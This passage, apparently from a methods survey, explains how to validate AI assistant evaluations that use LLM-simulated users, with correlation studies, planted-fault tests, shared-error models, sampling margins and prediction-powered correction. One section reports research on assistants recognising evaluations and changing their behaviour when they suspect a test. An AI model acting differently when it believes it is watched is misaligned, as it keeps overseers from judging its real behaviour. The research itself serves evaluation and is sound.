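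Afterwards, each participant rated the interaction from 1 to 10, using a scale that described what the scores meant. For example, 5 or 6 meant that the assistant had made errors or left things out and had only partly helped. Mathematics students also submitted an answer, and writers gave the finished document a separate rating. Dou and colleagues left out the mathematics conversations that ended after one turn, mostly because the tutor had given away the solution, and kept 427.

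GPT-4o then played the user on the same tasks, and a later version of GPT-4o rated each simulated conversation on the same scale. The simulated user gave no verdict, so the results are evidence about the two models working together.

Dou and colleagues compared simulated users with and without a profile. For mathematics, the best profile described the person's style of interaction, such as how often they asked for clarification. For writing, it also included their preferences for the document and their writing habits. The headline results are for 27 groups, made by dividing each assistant's conversations by three levels of difficulty or three types of document. Profiles raised $\rho$ from 0.61 to 0.77 in mathematics and from 0.55 to 0.70 in writing. The other two levels look quite different:

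| Task and simulated user | Single conversations | 27 groups | Nine assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no profile | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.97 |
| Mathematics, with profile | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Writing, no profile | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Writing, with profile | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.37 |

In mathematics, the numbers rise with averaging much as in the made-up example above. The profile slightly worsened the ranking of whole assistants, but with only nine assistants, a few swapped places could cause that drop.

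The low figures for ranking whole assistants on writing tasks mostly reflect how similar the assistants were. Seven of the nine had average human ratings between 8.45 and 8.82. If individual ratings vary by about 1.5 points, each average of 51 ratings has a standard error of about 0.2, so the human order of those seven is largely chance and no simulated user could be expected to reproduce it. The other two assistants, both versions of Microsoft's Phi-3, were clearly worse, at 7.45 and 5.92. Pearson's $r$, which uses the scores themselves rather than their ranks, was 0.93 for the same nine assistants with the full profile, mainly because the two weak assistants also scored low in the simulated conversations. Either the 0.93 or the 0.37 would be misleading on its own.

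Some of the disagreement comes from the judge and some from the simulated conversations. When the judge scored real people's conversations, its group-level correlation with their ratings was 0.83 in mathematics and 0.89 in writing. With the best simulated conversations, the correlation fell slightly in mathematics, to 0.77, and much more in writing, to 0.70, where so much depends on what the person wants to say.

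### Profiles taken from the answer

The profiles came from the same conversations that the simulated users were reproducing. A model read a student's conversation with a tutor, described the student's habits, and gave the description to a simulated student, who then worked with the same tutor on the same problem.

The list of habits includes how the user expresses frustration or enthusiasm and how they respond to corrections. A bad tutor can cause frustration, so a profile may contain information about the rating that the simulation is supposed to predict. Tennenholtz and colleagues described this problem with labels such as "easily frustrated". Dou and colleagues didn't test how much of the improvement comes from this information, which they could have done by taking each profile from the person's conversation with a different assistant. The correlations of 0.77 and 0.70 are therefore probably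 somewhat higher than an evaluator would get with a new assistant that has no human conversations yet.

A full profile may also be unnecessary. On writing tasks, telling the simulated user only how long its messages should be gave a group-level correlation of 0.71, compared with 0.70 for the full profile. That length range also came from the human conversation, but it contains far less information about how the conversation went. The choice of model to play the user made about as much difference as the profile did. With the same kind of profile, the correlation across five models ranged from 0.65 to 0.77 in mathematics and from 0.60 to 0.74 in writing.

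### People disagree with one another

No simulated user can closely match people's ratings of single conversations, because people's own ratings often differ. *SimulatorArena* contains 186 pairs of people who wrote about the same topic with the same assistant. The two people rated the interaction differently in 78.5% of these pairs, and their ratings differed by more than one point in 41.9%. Of the 34 such pairs in mathematics, 85.3% gave different ratings and 55.9% differed by more than one point. In 35.3% of the mathematics pairs, one person reached the right answer and the other didn't.

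Each pair had two separate conversations, so some of the disagreement comes from one conversation going better than the other. But people also disagree about the same text. *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) showed people 175 pairs of dialogues and asked which assistant the user would find more satisfying, or whether they were about the same. Two people judged each pair, and they gave the same answer only 47.4% of the time. Two judge models agreed with the people more often, 59.0% of the time on average.

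Agreement between people is a useful reference point for judging a model, but not a strict upper limit. A model that follows the common view can agree with people more than they agree with one another, because each person departs from that view in their own way. The judges were most reliable when they agreed with each other. Their choice then matched the human one 83.2% of the time, excluding ties.

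### The right order with the wrong scores

Correlation can't show whether simulated ratings are too high, and Dou and colleagues also rescaled the human ratings to remove differences between strict and lenient people before computing it. Their published averages allow a rough check. After the validation, they used the best simulated users to rate 18 assistants, including several that people had already rated. Here are six of them on mathematics:

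| Assistant | Rating from people | Rating in simulation | Correct answers, people | Correct answers, simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.20 | 8.66 | 66% | 76% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 7.98 | 8.60 | 65% | 84% |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.56 | 8.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 7.20 | 8.08 | 70% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.70 | 6.48 | 50% | 46% |
| Phi-3 medium | 5.67 | 6.35 | 79% | 51% |

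The human and simulated ratings put all six assistants in the same order, so $\rho$ is 1, but the simulated ratings are 0.57 points higher on average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also only 0.10 points ahead of GPT-4o mini in the simulated ratings, compared with 0.64 in the human ratings.

Simulated and human students match much less well on the share of correct answers than on the ratings. Simulated students using GPT-4 Turbo answered correctly 19 percentage points more often than human students, while those using Phi-3 medium did so 28 points less often. These gaps should be read with some caution because people and simulated users worked on different sets of problems, and Phi-3 medium's human figures come from only 33 conversations. Still, an evaluator could not rely on the good agreement in the ratings to tell how many students would solve their problem.

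A simulated user can also rate the assistant. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous and colleagues gave simulated users the *SimulatorArena* conversations, collected a rating of the assistant after each of its turns, and averaged the ratings. At every model size, the averages from their trained models correlated better with people's ratings than the averages from prompted models. People had written all the user messages, so this comparison tests only the simulated users' verdicts.

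### Rankings on other tasks

Studies of other tasks also find that simulated users rank whole assistants fairly well. *InterviewPlayground* (2026) tests AI systems that interview people for research. Its researchers paired human and simulated studies that used the same interviewer and topic, and found correlations between 0.74 and 1 on 10 of 12 measures. People's subjective experience was harder to predict. The researchers suggest that participants may have been partly rating the interview's interface, which simulated participants don't use.

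*AutoSim* (2026) ranked 12 search systems by how satisfied simulated users were and compared the result with a ranking from NIST, the US standards agency, based on how relevant the top results are. The two rankings agreed on the order of about 83% of pairs of systems ($\tau$ = 0.66). On a different collection with ten systems, $\tau$ was 0.56, with a confidence interval from 0.11 to 0.85. An interval that wide, from near-useless to excellent agreement, is typical when there are few systems to rank. The comparison is with relevance judgments, so it doesn't show that real searchers would have been as satisfied as the simulated ones.

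Two simulated users can agree with each other more closely than either agrees with people. *EIBench* (2026) tests how assistants handle emotional situations, and its rankings with Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the user correlated at 0.93. When people talked to pairs of anonymous assistants and picked the better one, their ranking correlated at 0.82 with Qwen3-Max's and 0.70 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. The researchers found that people cared more about how an assistant positioned itself, for instance with phrases like "let's figure this out together". Two models can overlook the same thing, so getting the same ranking from a second simulated user does not show that people would agree with it.

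Some human checks test only the judge. *Interactive Visual Gym* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) evaluates assistants that watch someone do a task and offer advice. In its human study, 45 people played a cooking game with three anonymous assistants over three rounds and ranked the assistants after each round. Two judge models scored every piece of advice for qualities such as factual accuracy, relevance and brevity. Among pairs of assistants where a participant had a preference, the preferred one had the higher score 78.5% of the time, which corresponds to a $\tau$ of $2 \times 0.785 - 1 = 0.57$.

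This is good evidence that the judges notice what people value. But the scores came from the participants' own games, with no simulated user involved. The benchmark's simulated users speak to the assistant at least 30 times as often as the participants did, so an assistant that people like because it stays quiet could score quite differently with them. Testing the whole evaluation would require comparing people's rankings with scores from simulated games.

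### Ratings from customers

In customer service, a model's ratings can be too high on some questions and slightly too low on others. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* surveyed human customers about the assistant after their τ-bench conversations and compared their answers with models' ratings of the same conversations. It looked most closely at GPT-5.1, whose overall agreement with people was about average among the models tested.

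GPT-5.1 rated the assistant's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did, which is more than half the range of the three-answer scale (no, partially, yes). It rated willingness to use the assistant again 0.83 points higher, on a five-answer scale, and task completion 0.15 points lower. These errors would partly cancel in a single average over the survey.

Part of the gap in human-likeness may come from the website, which showed participants traces of the assistant's reasoning and tool use. Some complained that this made replies look long-winded. A model that reads the conversation also hasn't had to wait for replies or retype an order number, which may help explain why the largest errors concern how the service felt. Evaluators therefore have particular reason to doubt a simulated user's report that it "would use this assistant again".

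### When the check fails and the customer is happy

The human customers were about as likely to consider a conversation successful when the assistant had failed τ-bench's automatic check as when it had passed. They considered 70.6% of the conversations that scored zero to be successful, and 33% of those with full marks to have failed or only partly succeeded.

One explanation is that the check is too strict. Audits of τ-bench found that many of its answer keys are wrong or reject good results that a customer would reasonably call a success.

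A rough calculation suggests that faulty keys can't explain all the disagreement between the customers and the check. About 180 of the study's 495 conversations scored zero, and the customers judged about 127 of those successful. If the limits that Cuadron and colleagues estimated (70% for the airline and 92% for the shop) apply here, about 73 conversations would have scored zero whatever the assistant did. Even if the customers judged all 73 successful, about 54 others would remain that the customers judged successful and the check was probably right to fail.

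The other explanation is that customers can't see that the result is wrong. If the assistant promises a refund to a credit card but sends it to a gift card, the customer sees the same conversation as if the refund had gone to the credit card. Participants could have found some of these errors in the traces on the website, but few would compare a tool log with a page of instructions, and none of them was actually owed a refund. Bodhwani and colleagues' results support this explanation, because they found that satisfaction ratings don't indicate whether the task succeeded. In the same study, two judge models reproduced people's satisfaction ratings with correlations of 0.85 and 0.83, about as well as people agreed with one another (0.85). A model's verdicts can therefore agree closely with people's while both miss the same errors.

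Some participants may also have made the mistake themselves. A participant who forgets to mention the second item on the list gets everything they asked for and reports success, but the database has no record of the second item's return.

The 33% may overstate the disagreement in the opposite direction. The survey let customers answer that the task had failed because of a policy that the assistant clearly explained. Of the conversations with that answer, 81% received full marks, as a correct refusal should. If the 33% includes these conversations, part of it reflects different definitions of success rather than disagreement about what happened. In other cases, the assistant probably served the customer poorly but still left the right entries in the database.

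A follow-up study could separate these explanations by telling each customer what the assistant had changed, for example "Your refund went to a gift card", and asking again whether the result was a success. Customers who still said yes would be evidence against the answer key, while those who changed their minds would show that they had lacked information the first time. Until someone runs this study, neither the customer's answer nor the check against the answer key can safely be used to judge the other.

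In the traveller example, agreement with human ratings is the right test for verdicts on whether the assistant was clear or pleasant. The traveller may not know whether the new flight lands before noon, so that verdict should be checked against the booking record, and a person who knows the policy should review disputed cases.

### Stopping where a person would

A simulated user's decision to end the conversation is a kind of verdict. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) tested this decision with people in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. Their assistants answer ambiguous questions such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, where the user could mean the 1947 film or the 1994 remake. The simulated user knows which film it means, accepts an answer that fits, and otherwise sends a correction so the assistant can try again.

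Nine people from the researchers' university read finished conversations along with the user's private meaning, and decided whether the last answer would have satisfied them. The comparison covers 89 conversations:

| | Simulated user accepted | Simulated user rejected |
|---|---|---|
| People were satisfied | 64 | 10 |
| People were not satisfied | 7 | 8 |

The simulated user and the people agreed on 72 of the 89 answers, or 81%. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call this high agreement, but people were satisfied with 74 of the answers, so a simulated user that accepted every answer would have agreed 83% of the time. Cohen's kappa works out at only about 0.37.

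The simulated user's acceptances were much more trustworthy than its rejections. People agreed with 64 of its 71 acceptances (90%) but only eight of its 18 rejections (44%, with a confidence interval from 25% to 66%). It still accepted almost half of the answers that people found unsatisfactory (seven of 15).

The researchers counted six of the disputed rejections as justified, because the answers looked fine but conflicted with what the user had meant, and four as too strict. Here again, people were satisfied with wrong answers. The readers didn't have the correct answer in front of them, and neither would a real person asking the question.

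The human readers also disagreed with each other. Ten of the conversations went to every reader. The eight readers whose responses the researchers used were unanimous on six of these ten and split four to four on one.

A wrong decision to continue gives the assistant another chance to find the right answer, but it also adds to the number of corrections, which the researchers count as a burden on the user. The study can't show whether people would have given up earlier, because readers judged only the last answer, and reading a transcript takes much less patience than answering a series of questions. For example, a real traveller might leave after the third question about seats, even if the fourth would have led to the right flight.

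The same readers also compared pairs of final answers to the same question. They found the two answers equally good in 39 of 96 pairs. In the other 57, the judge model's scores favored the answer the readers preferred 41 times (72%). This is clearly better than chance, but the judge still favored the answer they liked less in more than a quarter of those pairs.

### Ranking, absolute scores and single cases

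The evidence supports using simulated users to rank assistants that differ clearly in quality. They reliably identified the weak assistants in *SimulatorArena*, and most correlations between simulated and human scores for whole assistants in other studies are around 0.7 or higher. Simulated users are much less useful for choosing between two close competitors, so people should make that comparison. A difference of 0.1 points between average simulated scores may correspond to a large difference in human scores or to none.

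Absolute scores need to be checked against human results. A simulated rating of 8.5 or success rate of 70% doesn't mean that real customers would give the same rating or succeed as often. Liu and colleagues found with companion chatbots that changing the model that plays the user can shift every score, even when the ranking barely changes.

Subtracting the average error only partly solves the problem. In the example with four assistants, taking 1.8 points off each simulated rating gives 6.4, 6.6, 6.9 and 7.1. The overall average is now correct, but the worst assistant still scores 0.4 points too high and the best 0.4 too low. An evaluator could also widen the spread of the simulated ratings to match human ratings of several assistants, but would have to assume that the same correction applies to the next assistant. It is safer to have people test a sample of the new assistant's tasks too.

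Verdicts on single conversations are the least reliable. *SimulatorArena* found correlations of about 0.24 to 0.38 between simulated and human ratings, so a low simulated rating is weak evidence that a particular person would have been unhappy. It can still be a good reason to read the conversation, especially if two judges from different model families agree. A fact that a program can check, such as a $130 fare change when the limit was $100, doesn't depend on these correlations, so an evaluator can rely on it in a single case as long as the simulated traveller kept to its goal.

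## Stress-testing the evaluation and reporting its score

Checks on a simulated user rely on measures such as a realism score, a judge's rating of goal-keeping or a count of disclosures, and any of these can stay high after the simulated user has stopped working properly. An evaluator can test a measure by damaging the simulated user on purpose and seeing whether the score falls. For the traveller, this could mean deleting the $100 limit from the private goal and running the same tasks with the intact and damaged versions. A goal-keeping check that scores both versions the same would also miss a simulated user that forgets the limit by accident.

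### Ten planted faults

In November 2026, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues at UCLA and Arena, a company that ranks AI models, applied this method in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*. They used recorded sessions in which people worked with an assistant on things like web apps, games and posters. A model turned each session into a profile of the person's goal, constraints, style and stopping conditions. GPT-5.6-Terra then played that person in a conversation with a new assistant for up to 30 turns, once with the profile and instructions intact and once with a planted fault.

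They tested four earlier sets of quality checks. The first two came from SimulatorArena and SWE-Together. The third came from *VISTA* (Lu, Shea and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit whose checks include whether the simulated user's messages fit its profile, goal and knowledge. The fourth, which they call Sim2Real, is the behavioural part of the index in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*. They counted a set as catching a fault if at least one of its measures reliably fell.

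| Planted fault | What the damaged user does | SimulatorArena | VISTA | SWE-Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favouritism | Excuses one chosen assistant's mistakes | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Inherited complaint | Stays dissatisfied because the original assistant was bad | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Approval of broken work | Accepts results with errors or missing parts | Caught | Missed | Missed |
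| Early stop | Leaves after about half the real person's turns | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Everything at once | States all requirements in the first two messages | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Different goal | Pursues a plausible variant of the real goal | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| No constraints | Forgets requirements that were not in the opening message | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Different style | Writes in a contrasting manner | Caught | Missed | Caught |
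| Debugging help | Diagnoses problems and proposes fixes | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Different language | Switches language after the opening message | Caught | Caught | Missed |

SimulatorArena and SWE-Together each detected six of the ten planted faults, VISTA detected five and Sim2Real detected none. The researchers' own suite detected all ten, but they also chose the faults, so the perfect score mostly shows that the suite detects what they had in mind. Faults planted by another team would be a fairer test.

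The counting rule also favours suites with many measures. With eight independent measures, at least one would appear to fall after a harmless change about 18% of the time ($1 - 0.975^8$). Sim2Real has a single index, which had to fall in at least 97.5% of random draws of 100 sessions. It fell in 91% with the change of style, which counted as a miss.

The difference on favouritism is also smaller than "caught" and "missed" suggest. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues ranked the assistants using the simulated sessions and measured agreement with a reference ranking using Kendall's $\tau$. Favouritism lowered $\tau$ by 0.04 with their own method and by 0.03 with SimulatorArena's ratings, and only the confidence interval for SimulatorArena touched zero. Both drops are smaller than the 0.056 change in $\tau$ from swapping two neighbours in a ranking of nine assistants.

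Their method did much better when every conversation with the favoured assistant had a biased user. It then separated biased from unbiased sets of conversations with an AUC of 0.99, compared with 0.64 for the best earlier measure. But this check requires a trustworthy reference ranking, and an evaluator who already has one for the same assistants needs the simulation much less.

### A verdict from the user's reactions

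Agreement with the reference ranking is the first of three levels in the new suite. To rank the assistants, Claude Sonnet 4.6 labels each of the user's messages after the first as accepting, extending, correcting, redirecting or rejecting the work. The end of the session counts as a stop. The satisfaction total for a session is

$$s = N_{\text{accept}} + N_{\text{stop}} - N_{\text{correct}} - N_{\text{reject}}$$

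where each $N$ is the number of times that reaction occurs. Extending and redirecting count as zero. For each assistant, the researchers add up the counts from all its sessions and divide by the total number of labelled reactions, including stops.

Suppose the traveller corrects the assistant about the deadline, asks for an aisle seat, accepts the next offer and leaves. The total is $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$ across four reactions, or 0.25. The traveller who never learned about the connection accepts the booking and leaves, which gives $2/2 = 1$, the highest possible score, even though the assistant failed. The formula also adds a point for leaving, whatever the reason, so a traveller who rejects the only offer and leaves in disgust scores $(1 - 1)/2 = 0$ rather than a negative number.

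Reactions can be useful for goals with no end state to inspect, and they don't require asking the user for a rating. But their accuracy depends on how closely the user pays attention. In one pair of undamaged replays, the simulated user wanted a logo and banner for a YouTube channel. It called both results "perfect", although one assistant delivered two image files and the other only wrote prompts to paste into an image generator.

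The reference ranking comes from about 1,000 separate sessions per assistant with real people, but the same Claude model labelled the reactions of both the real people and the simulated users. If it labels a terse "ok" as acceptance when the person has given up, it probably does so for both groups, and the two rankings can agree partly because of that shared error. The reference ranking also measures how people reacted, not whether the assistant's work was correct.

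The second level compares groups of simulated and real users on the kinds of message they write, the length and pace of those messages, their reactions to errors, and how much of the important information they supply. The last measure is a useful supplement to a leakage rate because it penalises simulated users who give too little as well as those who give too much. If real users supply 40% of the important points and simulated users 60%, the odds are 0.67 and 1.5. Dividing the smaller by the larger gives a score of 44 out of 100.

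The third level checks whether each simulated user keeps the real person's goal, constraints and manner. This can be hard to judge. In an undamaged replay of another YouTube session, the simulated user chose a channel about internet mysteries, while the real person had chosen one about alternate history. VISTA and SWE-Together gave the simulated user full marks for keeping its goal, but the new suite rated the change as major drift. The full marks are defensible because the person had picked the topic from the assistant's suggestions, and a different assistant may well have suggested different topics.

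### Damaged users with better scores

Some of the measures improved when a fault was present, which is worse than missing it. When simulated users approved broken work, SimulatorArena's rating of the interaction rose by about one point out of ten. The combined scores from SimulatorArena, VISTA and SWE-Together all almost always ranked groups made up entirely of these damaged users above intact groups. An evaluator who used one of those scores to select good conversations would have kept the wrong ones. The table still lists SimulatorArena as catching the fault, because its score for writing style fell slightly.

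A simulated user who praises everything makes the conversation look smooth, which raises scores on measures that reward a pleasant interaction or a lack of frustration. Such measures can be sensible for rating an assistant but unsuitable for rating a simulated user.

The researchers' own second level had the same problem with users who stopped early, and its score rose by 7.7 points out of 100. The rise revealed an existing error in the intact simulated users, which wrote more messages than real people did, so cutting their sessions short made the numbers look more human. Only the third level detected the planted fault. The second level also tended to score groups higher when up to half their users approved broken work, probably because the intact users complained too much and the damaged ones brought the average closer to people's.

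Zhou, Hsu and colleagues then used the suite to compare six simulated users on 351 real sessions from 348 people in 23 languages. The overall score is the geometric mean of the three levels:

| Simulated user | Ranking of assistants | Group behaviour | Single sessions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New profile method, Claude Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 | 70 |
| SimulatorArena's method, GPT-5-mini | 57 | 79 | 74 | 69 |
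| New profile method, GPT-5.6-Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 | 64 |
| New profile method, GPT-5.6-Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 | 61 |
| τ²-Bench's method, GPT-4.1 | 33 | 82 | 74 | 59 |
| MIMESIS-9B | 27 | 82 | 61 | 51 |

The simulated users that behaved best were again not the best at ranking assistants. SimulatorArena's method put 30 of the 36 pairs of assistants in the reference order, while the overall winner put 26 in that order. MIMESIS, which closely matched human success rates on τ-bench, came last. It was trained for other tasks and saw only the assistant's messages, so good calibration on one benchmark evidently doesn't guarantee good results elsewhere.

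### Planting faults on a smaller scale

Faults are much easier to detect on average across many conversations than in a single one. The researchers pooled five faults that affect single sessions and set each measure's threshold so that only 5% of damaged conversations passed. At that threshold, the best measure passed 10% of the intact simulated conversations and 68% of real people's. Many intact simulations apparently had faults of their own. In one, a user who had insisted on an 8K image settled for a much smaller one. In another, a user asked for a calculator after a request for a calling app failed.

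Human raters also did poorly. When shown an intact replay and a damaged one, they scored 56% at picking out the damaged one, with half credit for "unsure". Reading a few conversations is therefore a weak substitute for a planted-fault test, though it can still reveal problems nobody thought to plant.

The number of conversations needed depends on how visible the fault is. In single sessions, the new suite's best measure scored the intact user higher about 75% of the time when the damaged one switched language, but only 56% of the time when it stopped early. By the usual approximation, and ignoring ties, an evaluator needs about 30 pairs of sessions for an 80% chance of detecting the language switch and about 540 for the early stop. For the traveller, it makes sense to start with faults that would change the verdict, such as a missing price limit, and to run more pairs if the check doesn't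 seem to detect them.

A related test changes the assistant's behaviour and keeps the simulated user the same. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) looks for places in recorded coding sessions where a person objected to something the assistant did, such as making a change that was later undone. If the assistant avoids that action, the simulated user should no longer object. The paper also paraphrases parts of sessions, which should not change the simulated user's behaviour. For the traveller, an evaluator could replace a $130 offer with an otherwise identical $80 one. A simulated user that still complains about the price is following a script, even if it scores well on other tests.

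### Several simulated users can be wrong together

Using a second or third model as the user can reveal how much a result depends on that choice, but their agreement doesn't prove that the result is right. Zerhoudi (2026), in *Wrong Together*, gives a useful way to see why. Let $\theta_H$ be the result with people and $\theta_s$ the result with simulated user $s$:

$$\theta_s = \theta_H + b + \iota_s$$

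Here $b$ is the error that all the simulated users share, and $\iota_s$ is the rest of each one's error, which averages to zero across them. If three simulated travellers give success rates of 76%, 78% and 80%, they differ from their average by −2, 0 and 2 points. If real people succeed 63% of the time, the shared error is 15 points, which can't be detected from the three simulated results alone.

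Zerhoudi measured this error with survey answers. Six models simulated respondents from 12 countries on 60 questions, and 58% of the variance in their errors was common to all six. On questions with ordered answers, random variation made up about 1% or less of the squared error for five of the six models, so additional runs would have done little to reduce their error.

About two thirds of the shared error was the same in every country, so it cancelled out when Zerhoudi subtracted one country's result from another's. Disagreement between the models also predicted errors in these differences (AUC 0.87) better than errors in single results (AUC 0.71). Setting aside the 20% of comparisons with the most disagreement lowered the share of wrong estimates from 63.7% to 54.8%, counting only cases where the data allowed a clear decision.

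Simulated users can rank assistants better than they can predict success rates, partly for the same reason. But the error doesn't cancel if a simulated user's patience raises a clumsy assistant's score by 20 points and a good one's by only five. Zerhoudi's evidence also comes from surveys, and errors in conversations may be less widely shared. On τ-bench, assistants have had higher success rates with some simulated customers than with human ones, and lower rates with others, depending on which model played the customer.

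### Assistants that recognise a test

An assistant may also behave differently because it recognises that the conversation is a test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had a separate instance of GPT-5.2 classify the model's conversations as tests or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of conversations from standard evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. The obvious clues included exam-style questions and requests for a file called solution.py. When the researchers took real conversations and had the model write only the next reply, the share labelled as tests was close to the 5.38% for real use.

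These evaluations did not use simulated users, but realism seems to matter in simulated conversations too. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) studied safety audits in which one model, the auditor, converses with the assistant and invents the results of the assistant's tool calls. Revising the auditor's messages for realism reduced how often four assistants mentioned being tested.

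Counting such mentions can miss cases where an assistant changes its behavior without saying why. In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues found that assistants reported slightly less confidence when the user appeared to be a well-known AI researcher, yet the newest Claude and GPT models almost never mentioned the user's identity in their reasoning. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) therefore measures both unprompted mentions and whether a model can identify a test when asked.

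None of these studies shows that an assistant serves simulated customers differently because it recognises them as simulated. To test this, an evaluator could have people and simulated users do the same tasks in the same fictional shop, then give a model the conversations and ask which customers were simulated. The shop would look equally artificial in both cases, so the model would have to rely on other differences in the conversations. If it can tell the two groups apart, the evaluator could then check whether the assistant treats them differently, such as in how often it asks for confirmation.

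### Sampling error and repeats

Suppose an assistant succeeds on 70% of 150 tasks, with one conversation each. The 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{150}} = 0.073$$

or about seven points either way. The result is compatible with anything from about 63% to 77%, even if the simulated user is perfect. A second assistant that scores 74% on its own set of 150 tasks is not clearly better, because the margin for the difference is about ten points. Giving both assistants the same tasks usually makes the comparison more precise.

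Four runs of each task produce 600 conversations, but treating them as 600 separate tasks gives a margin of error of 3.7 points, which is too small because tasks differ in difficulty and repeating them doesn't add new ones. If half of the variance comes from differences between tasks, four runs reduce the margin from 7.3 points to about 5.8, and even unlimited runs would reduce it only to 5.2. Repeats are still worthwhile because they show how consistently the assistant succeeds and are needed for measures such as pass^k.

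Results from small simulations can be unstable. *SimGym* (2026) uses simulated shoppers to predict whether a change to an online shop will make people add more items to their basket. With 50 simulated shoppers, two runs with identical settings agreed on the direction of the change for about 51% of shops, hardly better than chance. With 700, they agreed for about 73%.

The margin of error covers only random variation. For similar experiments, *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (2026) distinguishes between error due to a limited sample of simulated people and error in the simulation itself. A larger sample reduces only the first. If an assistant succeeds in 780 of 1,000 simulated conversations, the margin is only 2.6 points, even if its success rate with people is 15 points lower.

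### Correcting the score with human conversations

To correct the simulation's own error, an evaluator can have people do some of the tasks. Suppose the assistant succeeds on 78% of 1,000 tasks with a simulated user. On another 100 tasks, chosen at random from the same collection, both people and the simulated user take part. The assistant succeeds on 77% of these with the simulated user and 63% with people. The simulated user is 14 points too generous, so the corrected estimate is

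$$\hat\theta = 0.78 + (0.63 - 0.77) = 0.64$$

This is the basic form of prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023 for combining a few real measurements with many predictions. *Augmented Hypothesis Testing with Persona-Based LLM Simulations* (2026) describes the method and notes that the gain in precision depends on how well the predictions correlate with the real results.

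The simulated user doesn't have to be accurate, but the correction has other requirements:

- The paired tasks must be a random sample of the kind of tasks in the larger set. If people get only the easy ones, the correction will be wrong for the rest.
- People and simulated users must talk to the same version of the assistant, under the same rules for success.
- Nobody may adjust the simulated user to fit the paired results and then use those results for the correction.
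- The participants must resemble the customers the evaluator cares about. The method can't correct for role-playing or for a group of users that is missing from the sample.
- The usual margin of error also needs independent tasks and a reasonably large paired sample.

The correction is less powerful than it looks. Suppose the 100 paired tasks come out like this:

| | Success with a person | Failure with a person |
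|---|---|---|
| Success with the simulated user | 55 | 22 |
| Failure with the simulated user | 8 | 15 |

The correlation between the two results is 0.32, within the range that SimulatorArena found for ratings of single conversations. The human conversations alone give an estimate of 63% with a margin of 9.5 points. The corrected estimate is 64% with a margin of 10.7 points, so including the 1,000 simulated conversations made it less precise. They add useful information, but also the simulated user's errors on the paired tasks.

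A later version of the method, PPI++, avoids this by giving the simulated results a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = 0.63 + \lambda\,(0.78 - 0.77)$$

A weight of 0 leaves out the simulation, and a weight of 1 gives the original correction. For these figures, the best weight is about one third, which gives 63.3% with a margin of 9.0 points, only slightly narrower than the margin from using people alone. If the correlation were 0.8, the margin would be about 6.1 points, as if the evaluator had tested nearly 240 people instead of 100. When the correlation is low, simulating more tasks hardly narrows the margin.

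Reusing the 14-point correction for the next assistant, without testing more people, might remove only part of the error. Zerhoudi used errors measured in seven countries to correct survey estimates for five others, and the average error fell from 0.194 to 0.129, leaving about two thirds of it. A new assistant with a different style might change the simulated user's error more than a change of country changed the survey error.

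### What to report

A reader can't judge a success rate of 78% without knowing how the evaluator obtained it. For the example above, a short report could look like this, with invented figures for the second simulated user and the checks:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Main simulated user | 78% success on 1,000 tasks, one run each, margin 2.6 points |
| Repeats | On 100 of those tasks, success in all four runs for 58% |
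| Second simulated user, from another model family | 71% success on the same 1,000 tasks |
| Leakage | 35% of hidden goal elements volunteered, 20% never mentioned |
| Planted faults | Checks caught a missing price limit and early stopping, but missed favouritism |
| Human subset | 63% success with people on 100 random tasks, 77% with the main simulated user |
| Corrected success rate | 63%, margin 9 points |

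*Lost in Simulation* found that the result depends on which model plays the user, so the report should name the exact models and include the prompts. It should also give the two simulated users' results separately. Their average, 74.5%, would be further from the human result than the second simulated user's result is, but an evaluator without human data could not tell which simulated user was more accurate.

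The leakage rate is most useful when reported with the rules for what the simulated user may volunteer. Reporting separate success rates for conversations that broke those rules and conversations that followed them also helps. If the human subset is too small for a useful correction, the evaluator can still publish the paired results and call the 78% a simulated success rate.

### The cost of a conversation

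Simulated conversations are so cheap that the human subset usually dominates the budget. Published costs cover different tasks and leave out different things, so the comparison is only rough:

| Conversation | Cost each | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| People, SimulatorArena | About $11 | Tutoring and document writing, usually over 20 minutes |
| Simulated customers, Jain and Sandhu | $0.006 to $0.184 | The simulated user only |
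| UserLM-2.0 | About $0.001 | A valid conversation in plain chat |
| GPT-5.6-Sol, same test as UserLM-2.0 | About $2.05 | A valid conversation, after discarding many failures |

The last two rows include the cost of discarded attempts, which the price of a single conversation leaves out. Simulated users that operate a website cost more than those that only write messages, so Lu and colleagues count the tokens and actions used per turn as proxies for money and time.

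Jain and Sandhu suggest setting a minimum standard for following instructions and choosing the cheapest model that meets it. In their results, that would be GPT-4.1-mini at $0.006 a conversation if the minimum were 75%, and Gemma-31B at $0.018 if it were 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost ten times as much as Gemma-31B and followed its instructions less often, so a higher price doesn't guarantee a better simulated user.

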